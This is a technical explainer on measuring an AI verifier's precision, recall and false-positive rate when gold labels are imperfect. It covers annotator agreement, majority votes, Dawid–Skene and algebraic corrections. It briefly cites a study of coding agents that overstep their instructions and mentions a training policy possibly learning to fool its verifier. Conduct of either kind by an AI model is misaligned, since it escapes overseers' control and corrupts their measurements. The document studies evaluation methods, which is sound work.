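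Harder problems are also less likely to get a label. The first model produced a statement that Lean could read for 97.1% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition-style exercises, but for only 66.7% of the problems from the 2025 AIME competition. If auditors drop the problems without a usable statement, the audit set becomes easier than the set of problems the policy is actually given.

For problems in ordinary language, an expert has to approve the formal statement before a proof can count as a gold label. One approval can cover every attempt at a problem if the statement leaves a space for the answer. With ten attempts at each of 100 problems, the expert then reviews 100 statements instead of 1,000 outputs. A mistake in one statement can corrupt all ten labels for that problem, so the expert should review each one carefully.

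Trying to prove a statement can also expose a bad translation, especially if the proof is suspiciously easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof of the Lean version of Problem 124 from a database of Paul Erdős's open problems. Nobody had noticed until then that the Lean version was weaker than the question Erdős intended.

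## What does disagreement among gold annotators reveal?

Two annotators can give the same output different labels because one made a slip, such as misreading a line, because one lacks the expertise to see that a step is invalid, or because the written definition of "correct" leaves the case open and both labels are reasonable. The first two causes are noise, since a more careful or better-qualified annotator would find the right label. In the third case, no label is right until someone extends the definition, so collecting more votes doesn't resolve the disagreement.

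### Telling the causes apart

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, found all of these causes in the grading of eye photographs. Three retina specialists separately graded about 1,800 photographs for diabetic damage, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate damage or worse. Individual specialists had caught 74% to 82% of these before the discussion. Their majority vote had caught 88%, and they agreed on the other 25 only after discussion.

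The majority vote of three other ophthalmologists differed from the consensus on 193 photographs. In 69 of these, they had missed tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and in 39 the dispute was about whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. The specialists had also used different distances from the centre of the retina when deciding whether certain deposits indicated swelling. More care would not have resolved that difference, so they had to choose one distance and recheck the affected images.

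Auditors can identify many slips by asking annotators to give a reason for each label and judge their own reasons later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI* on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged everyone's reasons without seeing who had written them, and rejected 11.4% of their own.

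Removing labels that annotators had rejected on reviewing their own work raised Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Items still had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels, so some had more than one. The method is weaker at finding missing expertise, because an annotator who doesn't understand a step may give the wrong label and then accept it again on review.

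### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of outputs that two annotators label the same way. Suppose each annotator errs on 5% of the 1,000 outputs in the running example, independently of the other. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of outputs and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

Two people labelling at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

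kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

When 60% of the outputs are correct, each annotator labels 59% of the outputs correct (57% rightly and 2% mistakenly) and 41% incorrect. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.59² + 0.41² = 51.6% of outputs. With actual agreement at 90.5%, kappa is (0.905 − 0.516) ÷ (1 − 0.516), or about 0.80.

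The same annotators can get a very different kappa on another mix of outputs. If they label only the 560 outputs that the verifier accepted, 96.4% of which are correct, they still agree on 90.5%. But chance agreement rises to 84.9%, and kappa falls to 0.37. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, a model judge reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types. The paper attributes these low values largely to the rarity of the violations. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes Gwet's AC1 as more stable when one label dominates. In the example, AC1 is 0.82 on all 1,000 outputs and 0.89 on the accepted ones.

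Agreement measures cannot detect errors that annotators share. Suppose each annotator still errs on 50 of the 1,000 outputs, but 25 of those errors fall on the same outputs. Raw agreement rises to 95% and kappa to 0.90, although neither annotator has become more accurate. Both now give the same wrong label on 25 outputs, up from about 2.5, which is more than the verifier's 20 false positives. If they share all 50 errors, kappa is 1.

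*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) derives a formula that links kappa to annotators' error rates, but it requires independent errors and a known prevalence. Even then, one kappa fits many combinations of error rates. If 60% of outputs are correct, a kappa of 0.80 fits annotators who misjudge 5% of the correct outputs and 5% of the wrong ones. It also fits annotators who never reject a correct output but accept 13% of the wrong ones, which would be a serious fault in an audit of false positives.

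Kappa alone does not limit how many labels could be wrong. If every output has one right label, the raw count of disagreements gives a minimum but no maximum, so 95 disagreements mean the two annotators made at least 95 errors between them.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose three annotators each err independently on 10% of outputs. The majority label is wrong when at least two of them err. Exactly two err on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of outputs, and all three err on another 0.1%, so the majority's error rate is 2.8%, compared with 10% for one annotator.

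Now suppose half of each annotator's errors fall on the same 50 outputs, perhaps because a mistake in the answer key misleads everyone, while the other half remain independent.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators disagree | 270 | 142 |
| All three are wrong | 1 | 50 |
| The majority is wrong | 28 | 58 |

The majority's error rate doubles, yet the set looks cleaner because the annotators disagree on far fewer outputs. Scores based on disagreement have the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement, is zero for a unanimous panel whether it is right or wrong.

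Language models used as annotators share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 inference items, and used the majority of 100 human labels as the gold label for each item. Each model erred on 28% to 36% of the items. If the models' errors had been independent, after allowing for some items being harder than others, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous labels were wrong.

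Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 have 2.18 effective votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that this formula describes averaged errors, so it does not directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Choosing one model from each family did not help, as those seven models had 1.93 effective votes.

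Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those that divided the human annotators most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the humans agreed, the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for panels of ten humans, but that comparison is weaker because each simulated panel draws from the same human labels that set the gold standard.

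### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote counts a careful expert and a careless one equally. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates each annotator's error rates and the true labels together, without needing any gold labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two calculations that the method alternates. For correct and wrong outputs, the procedure is:

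1. Give each output a provisional probability of being correct, such as the share of annotators who labelled it correct.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate the prevalence and how often each annotator mislabels correct outputs and wrong ones.
3. Use those estimates to update each output's probability. Multiply the prevalence by the chance that a correct output would receive this set of labels, do the same for a wrong output, and divide the result for "correct" by the sum of the two.
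4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose the model estimates that 60% of outputs are correct, that Ana's labels are 95% accurate, and that Ben's and Carl's are each 75% accurate. Ana labels an output wrong, and the other two label it correct. The joint probability of these labels and a correct output is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.0169. For a wrong output, it is 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0238. The probability that the output is correct is therefore 0.0169 ÷ 0.0407, or 42%, so Ana's label outweighs the other two.

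The method depends on several assumptions:

- Annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known.
- An annotator's error rate is the same for easy and hard outputs. An extension called GLAD relaxes this by estimating a difficulty for each item.
- Each output belongs to one of a fixed set of classes. *AGORA* (2026) proves that if quality is really continuous, the model has a remaining error that more data does not remove.
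- Annotators are right more often than wrong. Swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout would fit the labels equally well, so something outside the model has to decide between the two versions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses the one that agrees with the majority votes.

Shared errors can make Dawid–Skene rate less accurate experts above a more accurate one. Suppose Ben and Carl make identical mistakes on 10% of outputs, while Ana errs independently on only 5%. Ben and Carl always agree, so the best-fitting estimates are that they never err and that Ana errs on 14%. In Kohli's main test, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It beat the majority on only one of four datasets, by 0.8 percentage points.

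The method also needs at least three annotators, unless it has information from elsewhere. Two annotators provide three independent proportions, which cannot determine the prevalence and four error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two language models as annotators. It took starting values from 400 human labels and built in the assumption that the models were usually right, so its estimates partly reflect those choices. (The same kind of model, called a latent class model, can also estimate a verifier's error rates.)

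### When the instructions cause the disagreement

Better instructions can raise agreement among the same annotators. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests reward models that judge responses to prompts with images. For long answers, three experts separately judged whether each response was correct, and the majority decided. In pilot rounds, some annotators raised questions that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which.

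The researchers rewrote the instructions, asking annotators to mark objective mistakes and serious omissions, such as a missing step in a mathematical solution, and to ignore ambiguous details. All three annotators then agreed on correctness 75% of the time, up from 61%. If their errors were independent and equally common, each annotator's error rate would have fallen from about 15% to 9%. But the new instructions also changed what counted as correct, so some of the gain came from asking a clearer question.

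*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of leaving an ambiguity in the instructions. Its benchmark has 624 claims, each with a cited web source, and includes planted errors. Six language models judged whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 decisions. A human reviewer confirmed the 870 unanimous decisions and settled the other 378, of which 263 concerned relevance and 115 factual support.

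The most common source of disagreement on relevance was the wording of the question. The relevance instructions asked, among other things, whether the source provided supporting information, which overlapped with the separate question about factual support. The models therefore split on sources that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim. Only one model dissented in 44% of the disputes, which might suggest occasional slips as well.

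Individual models matched the single human reviewer on 38% to 85% of the disputed relevance decisions and 43% to 67% of the disputed support decisions, where random guessing would match about half. The model at 38% was probably applying a different interpretation of the rule consistently, and the model at 85% may have scored high partly because it shared the reviewer's interpretation.

Leung and colleagues then tested eight models against these labels. GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on support, but both were part of the panel that produced the labels. On the disputed cases alone, GPT-5-mini still scored highest on relevance, while Claude Opus 4.6 no longer led on support. Its original lead had been within sampling error.

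### What each remedy does to the audit set

A majority vote keeps every output in the set and gives each a definite label, but it hides whether the annotators were unanimous or narrowly split. It also lets two annotators who overlooked a fault outvote the one who found it.

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared this with other ways of combining opinions. Two separate panels, each with three radiologists per image, labelled 1,100 chest X-rays. Each panel then discussed its disagreements anonymously online. Because no better standard was available, the researchers measured how closely the two panels agreed with each other, again using Krippendorff's alpha.

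| Finding | Majority vote | Positive if any reader reports it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Lung opacity | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Fractures are easy to miss but easy to confirm, so once one radiologist pointed one out, the others usually agreed. The same is true of a failing input or an invalid step in a proof, so one that a colleague has confirmed should outweigh two approvals. Judging fluid in the lungs depends more on where the reader sets the threshold, and the panels still differed considerably after discussion. Panels also reached opposite conclusions about a possible collapsed lung in one image, so a panel's consensus can depend on its members.

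Adjudication also keeps every output, and it can change the audited system's measured performance. Krause and colleagues scored their software on how well it ranked diseased images above healthier ones, where 1 is perfect. The last round of improvements raised the score from 0.960 to 0.986 against the specialists' consensus, but only from 0.978 to 0.986 against their majority labels, which would have hidden most of the improvement.

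An adjudicator who sees only disputes cannot correct errors that all the annotators share. In the example with shared errors, a perfect adjudicator who reviewed 142 outputs would only reduce the number of wrong labels from 58 to 50. If the dispute is over an open question, the adjudicator makes a new rule, which also applies to similar outputs that nobody disputed.

Auditors can instead keep the distribution of labels, recording a two-to-one vote as 0.67 rather than 1. James recommends this for subjective tasks, where the split is informative. But Guerdan and colleagues identify three sources of disagreement: real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and arbitrary choices by raters who find both labels reasonable. The vote share mixes these, so it is not the probability that an output is correct. If 60% of outputs are correct and three annotators each err independently on 10%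 of outputs, an output with two votes for "correct" and one for "wrong" is correct 93% of the time. Counting it as two-thirds correct would reintroduce noise that a majority vote removes.

Dropping disputed outputs changes which outputs the audit covers. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* scored each reader only on cases where the other two agreed, so the set of cases differed from reader to reader. Outputs that annotators dispute are often hard for the verifier too. Suppose annotators dispute 100 of the 1,000 outputs, 50 correct and 50 wrong, and the verifier misjudges 20 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Dropping these 100 outputs raises the verifier's recall from 90% to 92.7% and lowers its false-positive rate from 5% to 2.9%, although the verifier has not changed. Labelling unresolved cases "undetermined" instead keeps them in the set.

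## How do wrong gold labels bias measured precision and recall?

Voting and adjudication reduce the number of wrong gold labels but rarely eliminate them. Scoring a verifier against imperfect labels measures how often it agrees with them, which isn't the same as how often it is right. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* (McHugh, Snyder and Yager, 2019) calls the measured version of sensitivity (recall) "positive percent agreement" to distinguish it from true sensitivity. How far measured precision and recall are from their true values depends on how many gold labels are wrong and how common correct outputs are. Whether they are too high or too low depends mostly on whether the verifier also misjudges the outputs that have wrong gold labels.

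### When gold errors are independent of the verifier's

Suppose the gold labels in the running example have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 95%. Annotators then label 582 of the 600 correct outputs as correct and the other 18 as wrong. They label 380 of the 400 wrong outputs as wrong and the other 20 as correct. Only 38 of the 1,000 labels are mistaken.

Suppose also that the errors are conditionally independent. The verifier then accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 5% of the wrong ones, whether or not the annotators labelled them properly. Of the 602 outputs labelled correct, it accepts 523.8 of the 582 that really are correct and 1 of the 20 that are not. Of the 398 labelled wrong, it accepts 16.2 of the 18 correct outputs and 19 of the 380 wrong ones. (The fractions are averages over many such audits.)

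| | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | 524.8 | 35.2 | 560 |
| **Verifier rejects** | 77.2 | 362.8 | 440 |
| **Total** | 602 | 398 | 1,000 |

Measured recall is 524.8 out of 602, or 87.2%, compared with a true 90%. The measured false-positive rate is 35.2 out of 398, or 8.8%, compared with a true 5%. Measured precision is 524.8 out of 560, or 93.7%, compared with a true 96.4%. The verifier looks worse than it is on all three measures, and its measured false-positive rate is about 1.8 times the true rate.

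The same steps work for any audit. Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the gold sensitivity and *c* the gold specificity:

measured recall = (recall × *p* × *s* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*))

measured false-positive rate = (recall × *p* × (1 − *s*) + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*) × *c*) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

In the first formula, *p* × *s* is the share of all outputs that are correct and labelled correct, and (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) is the share that are wrong but labelled correct. The denominator is the sum of these two shares. The numerator multiplies each share by the rate at which the verifier accepts outputs in that group, then adds the results. The second formula does the same for outputs labelled wrong, where *p* × (1 − *s*) is the share that are correct and (1 − *p*) × *c* is the share that are wrong. An appendix to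 *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives the same products for a model judge scored against imperfect human labels.

Each measured rate is therefore a weighted average of the true recall and the true false-positive rate, which are 85 points apart here. Correct outputs make up 4.5% of those labelled wrong, which raises the measured false-positive rate by 3.8 points (4.5% of 85). Wrong outputs make up 3.3% of those labelled correct, which lowers measured recall by 2.8 points. If the verifier accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, independent gold errors can only lower measured recall and raise the measured false-positive rate.

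The total number of outputs labelled correct does not reveal this. It is 602, close to the true 600, because the 20 incorrect outputs labelled correct nearly offset the 18 correct outputs labelled incorrect.

Precision has a simpler formula, because gold errors don't change which outputs the verifier accepted:

measured precision = precision × *s* + (1 − precision) × (1 − *c*)

Measured precision can't exceed the gold sensitivity, here 97%, but gold errors can still push it above the true precision. With these gold labels, this happens when true precision is below 0.05 ÷ (0.03 + 0.05), or 62.5%, the point at which the two kinds of error cancel. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, gives an example in which 10% of 1,000 cases are positive, the classifier has a recall and specificity of 80%, and the reference labels have a sensitivity and specificity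 of 90%. With independent errors, measured recall is 50%, below the true 80%, but measured precision is 34.6%, above the true 30.8%.

### Gold errors in one direction

If annotators sometimes label a correct output wrong but never label a wrong one correct, and their errors are independent of the verifier's, measured recall is still exactly right, but the measured false-positive rate is too high and measured precision is too low. This labelling pattern could occur in an audit whose answer key omits some valid forms.

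Pavlou and colleagues describe a similar case from medicine. A study of chest scans for COVID-19 used a single PCR test as its reference standard, and PCR can miss early infections. When the scan detected an infection that the PCR test missed, the result counted as a false positive for the scan. The scan's measured specificity was only 25%, which the researchers acknowledged might be an underestimate. They also thought the measured sensitivity of 97% might be too high. That could happen if the scan and the PCR test tended to miss the same patients, but not if the PCR misses were independent of the scan's results.

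### The floor on measured error

Now suppose an improved verifier makes no false positives but still has a recall of 90%. It accepts 540 outputs, all of them correct. Annotators have mislabelled 16.2 of these as wrong, so its measured false-positive rate is 16.2 out of 398, or 4.1%. If the auditors used only verifiers with a measured rate below 3%, they would reject this one. A perfect verifier would have a slightly higher measured rate, 4.5%, because it would accept all 18 mislabelled correct outputs.

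McHugh and colleagues found the same problem in simulated medical trials. If a trial requires 99% sensitivity or specificity and the reference standard misclassifies 5% of patients, a perfect test has a more than 99.999% chance of failing. In a simulation with 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, a 5% error rate in the reference lowered an imperfect test's measured sensitivity from 97.0% to 92.9% and its specificity from 85.0% to 79.4%.

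The floor matters more as the verifier improves. The next table keeps recall at 90% and uses the same gold labels throughout.

| True false-positive rate | Measured rate | Share of measured false positives that are gold errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.2% | 18% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 46% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 81% |
| 0% | 4.1% | 100% |

As a verifier improves, mistakes in the gold labels account for a larger share of its measured errors. These labels are good enough to show that a verifier with a true error rate of 20% is poor. They are much less useful for measuring progress from 5% to 1%, because the measured error rate falls only from 8.8% to 5.0%.

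Image classification provides evidence of this pattern. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a human relabelling of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that one fairly old classifier had misclassified, 28% had wrong labels. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group had misclassified, the share was 61%, or 69% according to a second relabelling. This suggests that when many classifiers all misclassify an image, the label is often wrong, though the 61% does not measure the share of wrong labels among any single strong classifier's mistakes.

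A reference can also be less accurate than the test it is meant to evaluate. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) simulated a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity against a reference with 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity. At the study's prevalence of 30%, the formula above gives the test a measured sensitivity of 53%.

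### Checking the effect on a real trial

McHugh and colleagues also examined a trial of a sepsis test in 447 patients. A panel of three experts diagnosed each patient, and the hospital's doctors had made their own diagnosis. For the 290 patients on whom everyone agreed, the test scored 0.887 on a measure of how well it ranked patients with sepsis above the others (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For all 447 patients, the score was 0.818. The researchers estimated from the experts' disagreements that about 7.5% of the diagnoses in the full group were wrong. When they added random errors at that rate to the 290 agreed diagnoses, the score fell to 0.815, close to the 0.818 observed in the full group.

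The match is evidence that label errors caused the drop, but not proof. Patients whose diagnoses experts disagree on are probably harder for the test too, which would lower its score even if every diagnosis were right. Measured specificity also rose slightly, from 33.9% to 34.7%, whereas the simulated errors lowered it to 31.3%.

### When gold errors fall on the verifier's mistakes

So far the gold errors have made the verifier look worse, because most of them were on outputs it had judged correctly. Gold labels can also be wrong on outputs the verifier misjudged, for example when annotators and the verifier rely on the same faulty answer key.

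The same 38 gold errors could instead overlap more with the verifier's own errors. In this example, the verifier accepts 10 of the 20 wrong outputs labelled correct, compared with 1 if the two kinds of error were independent. It rejects 12 of the 18 correct outputs labelled wrong, compared with 1.8 under independence.

| | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | 544 | 16 | 560 |
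| **Verifier rejects** | 58 | 382 | 440 |
| **Total** | 602 | 398 | 1,000 |

The measured false-positive rate is now 16 out of 398, or 4.0%. Measured recall is 544 out of 602, or 90.4%, and measured precision is 544 out of 560, or 97.1%. The verifier looks better than it is on all three measures. The verifier, its true error rates, gold sensitivity and gold specificity are all unchanged.

Wrong gold labels change the measured number of false positives in two ways. They remove any of the verifier's 20 actual false positives that annotators also labelled correct, and they add correct outputs that the verifier accepted but annotators labelled wrong. The direction changes because more are added than removed under independence, which gives 20 − 1 + 16.2 = 35.2 measured false positives, while more are removed than added in the new table, which gives 20 − 10 + 6 = 16.

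Some overlap between the verifier's errors and the label errors is therefore not enough to make the verifier look better than it is. If it had accepted only 5 of the 20 wrong outputs labelled correct, and rejected only 6 of the 18 correct outputs labelled wrong while accepting the other 12, it would have 20 − 5 + 12 = 27 measured false positives. The measured rate would be 6.8%, still above the true 5%. An auditor who knows only that the errors overlap can't tell which way the measured rate is biased.

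With the same 38 gold errors, the measured false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 9.5%, and measured recall from 86.7% to 93.0%. The extremes occur when annotators repeat all 20 of the verifier's false positives and when every gold error falls on an output that the verifier judged correctly.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, calculated similar limits for radiology models scored against labels that a language model had extracted from written reports. In their example, 30% of patients have the disease, the labels have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the radiology model has 80% for both. Depending only on where the errors fall, measured sensitivity can be anywhere from 61.8% to 91.2%. (The paper gives the upper limit as 81.6%, but that figure divides by the number of cases the model called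 positive, which makes it a precision.)

Overlapping errors can also bias two measures in opposite directions. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example in which the reference test detects only half of infected patients but gives no false positives. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the two tests' misses are independent, measured sensitivity is also 80%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, measured sensitivity rises to 96%, because the reference test also misses most of the patients the new test misses, so they are not counted as infected. Measured specificity is still too low, at 84% compared with the true value of 90% that the example's other figures imply.

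### How prevalence changes the bias

When gold labels are imperfect, measured recall and false-positive rate depend on prevalence, which they don't when the labels are perfect. The next table uses the original verifier, which has a true recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and independent gold errors at the same rates as before.

| Share of outputs that are correct | Measured recall | Measured false-positive rate | Measured precision | True precision |
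|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75.5% | 5.7% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| 60% | 87.2% | 8.8% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 23.8% | 96.4% | 99.4% |

When most outputs are correct, the few that annotators mislabel as wrong still make up a large part of the "wrong" group. If 90% of outputs are correct, annotators label 27 correct outputs and 95 wrong outputs as wrong. The verifier accepts most of the 27, and these count as false positives, so its measured false-positive rate is nearly five times the true rate. When most outputs are wrong, mislabelled outputs make up a large part of the "correct" group instead, which lowers measured recall.

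This could easily lead auditors who test a verifier throughout a training run to think the policy is learning to fool it, when the policy is only getting better at the task. As the policy improves from 20% to 90% correct, the measured false-positive rate rises from 5.7% to 23.8%, even though the verifier is as reliable as before.

Chavoshi and colleagues show that even a perfect model can score badly against imperfect labels. If 10% of patients have the disease and the labels have perfect sensitivity but only 90% specificity, the model's measured sensitivity is about 53%. Out of 1,000 patients, the labels correctly mark 100 as diseased but also mark 90 healthy patients as diseased, and the model's correct negatives on those 90 are counted as misses. (The paper's abstract attributes this result to labels with 95% specificity, which would give 69%.) At a prevalence of 90%, labels with 90% sensitivity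 similarly lower a perfect model's measured specificity to about 53%.

For a given verifier, which gold-label errors cause more bias depends on the mix of outputs. Wrong outputs labelled correct matter most when correct outputs are rare, while correct outputs labelled wrong matter more when correct outputs are common, as they are late in training. Auditors who mainly want the false-positive rate can reduce the bias by choosing problems that the policy often gets wrong, although the verifier may behave differently on those.

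Prevalence also affects the bias from overlapping errors. In Foody's example, when every reference error coincides with a classifier error, a true recall of 80% is measured as 94.4% at 10% prevalence and 91.2% at 30% prevalence.

The bias can carry over into later calculations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to estimate how many of a model's answers are correct from the share that a judge accepts and the judge's measured error rates. The method assumes that the human labels used to measure those rates are correct. If auditors apply the rates measured in the running example, 87.2% and 8.8%, to new batches, they would estimate that 16.8% of outputs are correct when 20% are, and about 93% when 90% are. They would therefore overstate the policy's improvement between the two batches.

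### Comparing two verifiers

Gold errors often distort the result less when auditors only want to know which of two verifiers is better, because both are scored against the same labels. In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually had a limited effect on the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's errors were not.

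A limited bias can reverse the ranking of two verifiers with similar false-positive rates. Suppose one verifier has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, while another has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. With the independent gold labels in the running example, their measured false-positive rates are 5.4% and 4.6%. The first verifier appears to make more false positives because it accepts more of the correct outputs that annotators labelled as wrong.

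### Twenty-eight corrected labels

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. It compares GPT-6 Astra with JEV, an inexpensive judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. One of the tests was HaluEval, a benchmark in which a judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer or the answer is "hallucinated".

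The researchers reviewed disputed labels in a subset of 240 answers and replaced 28 of them. They did not rerun either judge.

| | JEV, original labels | GPT-6, original labels | JEV, corrected labels | GPT-6, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors out of 240** | 30 | 32 | 10 | 4 |
| **Brier score** | 0.176 | 0.245 | 0.062 | 0.032 |

The Brier score measures the quality of the probabilities, and lower is better. For each answer, it squares the gap between each verdict's stated probability and the ideal value (1 for the right verdict, 0 for the other), then adds the squares. JEV scored better on the original labels and GPT-6 on the corrected ones. The ranking reversed in the same way on two other measures of probability quality.

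Confidence helps explain why. A judge that gives one verdict a 95% probability scores 0.005 if the label agrees and 1.805 if it doesn't, so a wrong label makes the score much worse for a judge that is confident and right. On the full set of 3,000 HaluEval answers, GPT-6 gave its verdict at least a 90% probability about 96% of the time, compared with 83% for JEV.

The published counts also show that wrong gold labels can both make correct verdicts look like errors and hide real errors. They imply that GPT-6, the more accurate judge, disagreed with all 28 wrong labels. Those labels therefore produced 28 of its 32 apparent errors (88%) and hid none of its real mistakes. JEV disagreed with 24 of the wrong labels, which produced 24 of its 30 apparent errors (80%). It agreed with the other four, which hid four of its real mistakes.

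Correcting the labels mattered much less where the judges' scores were far apart. On JudgeBench, which tests harder questions of correctness, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14.6 points on the original labels and by 16.0 points according to the human review.

The HaluEval result is limited because the review was not a random audit. It covered the 36 answers on which at least one judge disagreed with the label, plus 6 on which both judges agreed with it. The other 198 labels went unchecked, so any error shared by both judges and the label remains in the corrected figures. The review found no errors in the 6 extra labels, but that would happen about one time in four even if 20% of such labels were wrong.

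The reviewers were not independent of the study either. One member of the research team labelled the answers without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. A language model made the second pass, though the plan called for a person, and one of the paper's authors decided the labels for the three HaluEval answers on which the two passes disagreed. Li and colleagues therefore present the corrected scores as a test of how much the results depend on the labels, rather than as a new measurement of either judge's accuracy.

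## Can the estimates be corrected for wrong gold labels?

Yes, if auditors know how often the gold labels are wrong and those errors are independent of the verifier's. Simple algebra then recovers the verifier's true error rates, apart from sampling error. But auditors are seldom sure of the gold labels' error rate or of the independence, and a small mistake about either can leave the corrected estimate further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

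### Working back from the labels

The correction treats accepted and rejected outputs separately. In the running example with independent gold errors, the verifier accepted 560 outputs, and annotators labelled 524.8 of them correct. Gold specificity is 95%, so annotators label 5% of wrong outputs correct. If all 560 were wrong, they would have labelled 28 correct. Annotators label 97% of correct outputs correct, so each output that is really correct raises the expected count by 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92. The number of correct accepted outputs is therefore (524.8 − 28) ÷ 0.92 = 540.

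Annotators labelled 77.2 of the 440 rejected outputs correct, and the same steps give (77.2 − 22) ÷ 0.92 = 60 correct outputs. The corrected counts match the true table, with a recall of 540 out of 600 (90%) and a false-positive rate of 20 out of 400 (5%).

With *s* for gold sensitivity and *c* for gold specificity, the general formulas are:

corrected recall = (accepted outputs labelled correct − (1 − *c*) × accepted outputs) ÷ (all outputs labelled correct − (1 − *c*) × all outputs)

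corrected false-positive rate = (*s* × accepted outputs − accepted outputs labelled correct) ÷ (*s* × all outputs − all outputs labelled correct)

Medical statisticians published versions of this correction in 1966 (Gart and Buck) and 1981 (Staquet and colleagues). *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives it step by step and shows that all three versions are equivalent. An appendix to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the same correction for model judges scored against imperfect human labels. The correction works unless *s* + *c* equals 1, in which case the labels carry no information about which outputs are correct.

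### How much the inputs matter

Of the two gold accuracy rates, the formula for recall uses only specificity, and the formula for the false-positive rate uses only sensitivity. In the example, corrected recall changes only a little if auditors assume a different gold specificity. It is 90.6% if they assume 94% instead of 95%, and 89.4% if they assume 96%. The corrected false-positive rate changes much more with the assumed gold sensitivity.

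| Assumed gold sensitivity | Corrected false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.8% |
| 98% | 6.3% |
| 97% (the true value) | 5.0% |
| 96% | 3.6% |
| 93% | −1.2% |

This is because the formula subtracts one large number from another. At a gold sensitivity of 97%, the numerator is 543.2 − 524.8, or 18.4, and each percentage point of sensitivity changes it by 5.6. Auditors would need to know their annotators' sensitivity to well within a percentage point to tell a false-positive rate of 5% from one of 4%.

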